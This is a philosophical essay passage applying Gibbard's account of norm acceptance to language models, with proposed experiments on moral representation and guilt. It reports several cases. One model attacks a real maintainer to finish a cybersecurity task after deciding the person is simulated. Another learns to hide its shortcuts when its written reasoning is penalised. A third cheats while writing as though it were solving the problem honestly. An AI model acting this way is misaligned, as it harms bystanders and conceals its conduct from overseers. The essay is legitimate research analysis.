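Mythos 5 resembles one of Milgram's subjects. Both have a task from someone in charge, and finishing an assigned task is usually a good norm to follow. Both put the task ahead of a stranger's interests, and both would say they shouldn't if someone asked them outside the task. Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably drawn towards completing its task, though they admit their evidence is indirect because they know little about how Anthropic trained it. We could say that Mythos 5 was in the grip of a norm of finishing the job.

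The comparison fails in several ways. Milgram's subject hears a man protest and has every sign that he is hurting him, and on Gibbard's reading he is torn between two norms. Mythos 5 often shows no such conflict, either because the harm never comes up in its reasoning or because it has decided that the maintainer isn't real. It is more like a subject who tells himself that the man behind the wall must be an actor. (In Milgram's laboratory that subject would have been right.)

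Milgram's subject also judges and acts as one person. He can be ashamed on the way home, talk it over with his wife, and walk out the next time an experimenter tells him to continue. In the experiments on Mythos 5, the researchers questioned the model in one continuation of the task and let it act in another, so the model that attacked never had access to the answer that the attack would harm a real person. Gibbard's idea of governance is that the conclusions people reach in discussion influence what they do afterwards, but these experiments show only that the model's answers and conduct conflict when neither can affect the other.

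A more direct test would be to ask the model about the attack, keep its answer in context, and then let it continue. If it stopped, we could say that its verdict had guided its behavior, at least while the verdict stayed in context. If it found a new reason to think the maintainer was simulated, that would be strong evidence that the verdict had no effect on what it did. The order of these steps would matter, because a model that has just been questioned about an attack may also guess that somebody is watching for one.

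Gibbard's looser account of acceptance leaves more room for Mythos 5 to accept the norm. It counts the man who gets drunk every Saturday as planning to stay sober, because his resolution is the kind of state that usually governs what he does. Perhaps Mythos 5 likewise accepts the norm but fails to follow it during long, frustrating technical tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that its training may generalize less well to such tasks than to direct questions. They tested models only on cybersecurity challenges, so their results don't show how the model behaves in other kinds of work. If it reliably spares bystanders there, even when sparing them makes the work harder, the comparison with the drinker would be fair.

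### When training changes the words

Developers train models on what the models write, so a model's avowal of a norm is weaker evidence that it accepts the norm than a person's avowal is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the model of that name, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, but features of the model's solutions that are associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

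In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the other run.

This is not a direct test of moral avowal, because the model was describing its methods, not avowing a norm against cheating. But a developer can reward a model for saying that cheating is wrong just as easily as for not mentioning that it cheats. The episode also undermines one way of checking whether a model accepts the norms it states. Gibbard defines acceptance by what someone would avow when not censoring himself. With people, we have some idea of where to find uncensored avowals, for instance in what the employee says about long hours to his friends. A model's written reasoning is the closest thing it has to such private talk, and the penalty taught the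 model to censor that reasoning.

A model's words can also fail to match its conduct when training doesn't penalize it for mentioning cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained openly available models on tasks where they could cheat. Adding a penalty for drifting too far from the original model produced a model that cheated while writing as though it were really solving the problem. An honest-sounding style was presumably closer to how the original model wrote, so the model could keep that style without being penalized and still earn the reward by cheating.

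### Representing norms

If a model's words are unreliable, we might hope to find its norms inside it. Yu and colleagues looked for moral concepts in 14 medium-sized models, using a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they found a direction inside the model by comparing violations of that kind with other violations, much as Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion vectors.

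They then had the models read Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. The directions separated the posts much as the human labels did. In part of the work, they compared moral violations with breaches of mere convention, the contrast Turiel drew for children. When they added a direction to a model's activations, its moral answers shifted as they predicted.

This is good evidence that models do more than match moral words. A model has organized concepts of different kinds of wrong, and these concepts affect what it writes. But Clara has organized concepts of the village's norms too, and if someone tampered with her notes on boat sales, her verdict on Agnes would shift predictably. A representation can affect someone's answers whether she is working out what a code says, predicting what the neighbours will say, or deciding for herself.

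Yu and colleagues found that this structure emerges in the first stage of training, when a model only learns to predict text, and that later training selectively rewires it. After the first stage, a model will continue a burglar's boasts as readily as a sermon against theft. To do this well, it has to represent both speakers' norms, but it doesn't have to accept either speaker's. If a model comes to accept norms at all, it more likely does so during later training, which rewards it for some answers and actions over others. We would have to find out whether the direction for care is active when an agent is about to harm someone during a task, and whether suppressing that direction makes the harm more likely.

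The five concerns also sort wrongs by subject matter, but don't explain what makes them all wrongs. Gibbard wants to explain that in terms of guilt and anger. A model could represent unfairness and disloyalty in detail without connecting either with guilt.

### Norms for guilt

To test whether a model accepts norms for guilt in particular, we would have to ask about guilt separately from wrongness and from what people are likely to feel. A model that accepts these norms should answer that guilt would be useful but not apt for the innocent prisoner whose parole depends on feeling guilty. It should answer that a thief who is delighted with himself won't feel guilty, though guilt would be apt, and that the mourner was wrong to be rude, though guilt may not be apt. Many models have presumably been trained on Gibbard and his critics, so the test would need new cases with the same structure.

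If a language model accepts norms for guilt and resentment, its moral verdicts should be consistent. Suppose it says that a woman did wrong without any excuse, and also that she has no cause for guilt. We can point this out and see whether it withdraws one of the claims or finds a reason for keeping both. We could also tell it that most people in a survey said they would resent her. Someone who only predicts what his neighbours will say would change his answer at once. Someone who accepts the norm might wonder whether the others had noticed something he had missed, but he would keep his view if they hadn't.

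A model's judgments about its own acts may be the most revealing. Suppose a model acting as an agent carelessly deletes a folder that a programmer told it to leave alone. If we ask whether guilt would be apt, it may reply that it has no feelings. As Vera could point out, that only tells us whether it feels guilt. We could ask the same question about a human contractor who deleted the folder just as carelessly. If the model condemns the contractor and clears itself, it should give a relevant difference between the two cases. The difference might be that a feeling can't be apt for an agent that can't have it, which is debatable, but then the model should also say that guilt can't be apt for Vera.

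A model's verdicts about guilt could also govern what it does for other people. Suppose a woman feels guilty about an accident she couldn't have prevented, and a model tells her that her guilt isn't warranted. She then asks it to write to the injured man's family on her behalf. If it writes a letter in which she begs forgiveness for what she did, its verdict has done little to govern its actions. If it suggests a letter of sympathy instead, and explains why when she objects, that is a little evidence that it meant what it said.

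None of this tests whether the norms would govern the model's own guilt if it had any. We had to imagine a drug that gave Vera the feeling for an afternoon, but researchers can do something similar to a model by artificially activating a "guilty" vector. They could do this after the model has concluded that it did nothing wrong, and measure whether that conclusion weakens the vector's effects, such as needless apologies. They would also need to test a conclusion that somebody else is innocent, because the vector responds to whatever emotion is relevant to the text, and any talk of innocence might weaken its effects. If only the conclusion about the model's own act weakened them, it would be doing what Gibbard thinks our judgments do when they lead us to give up guilt that isn't apt.
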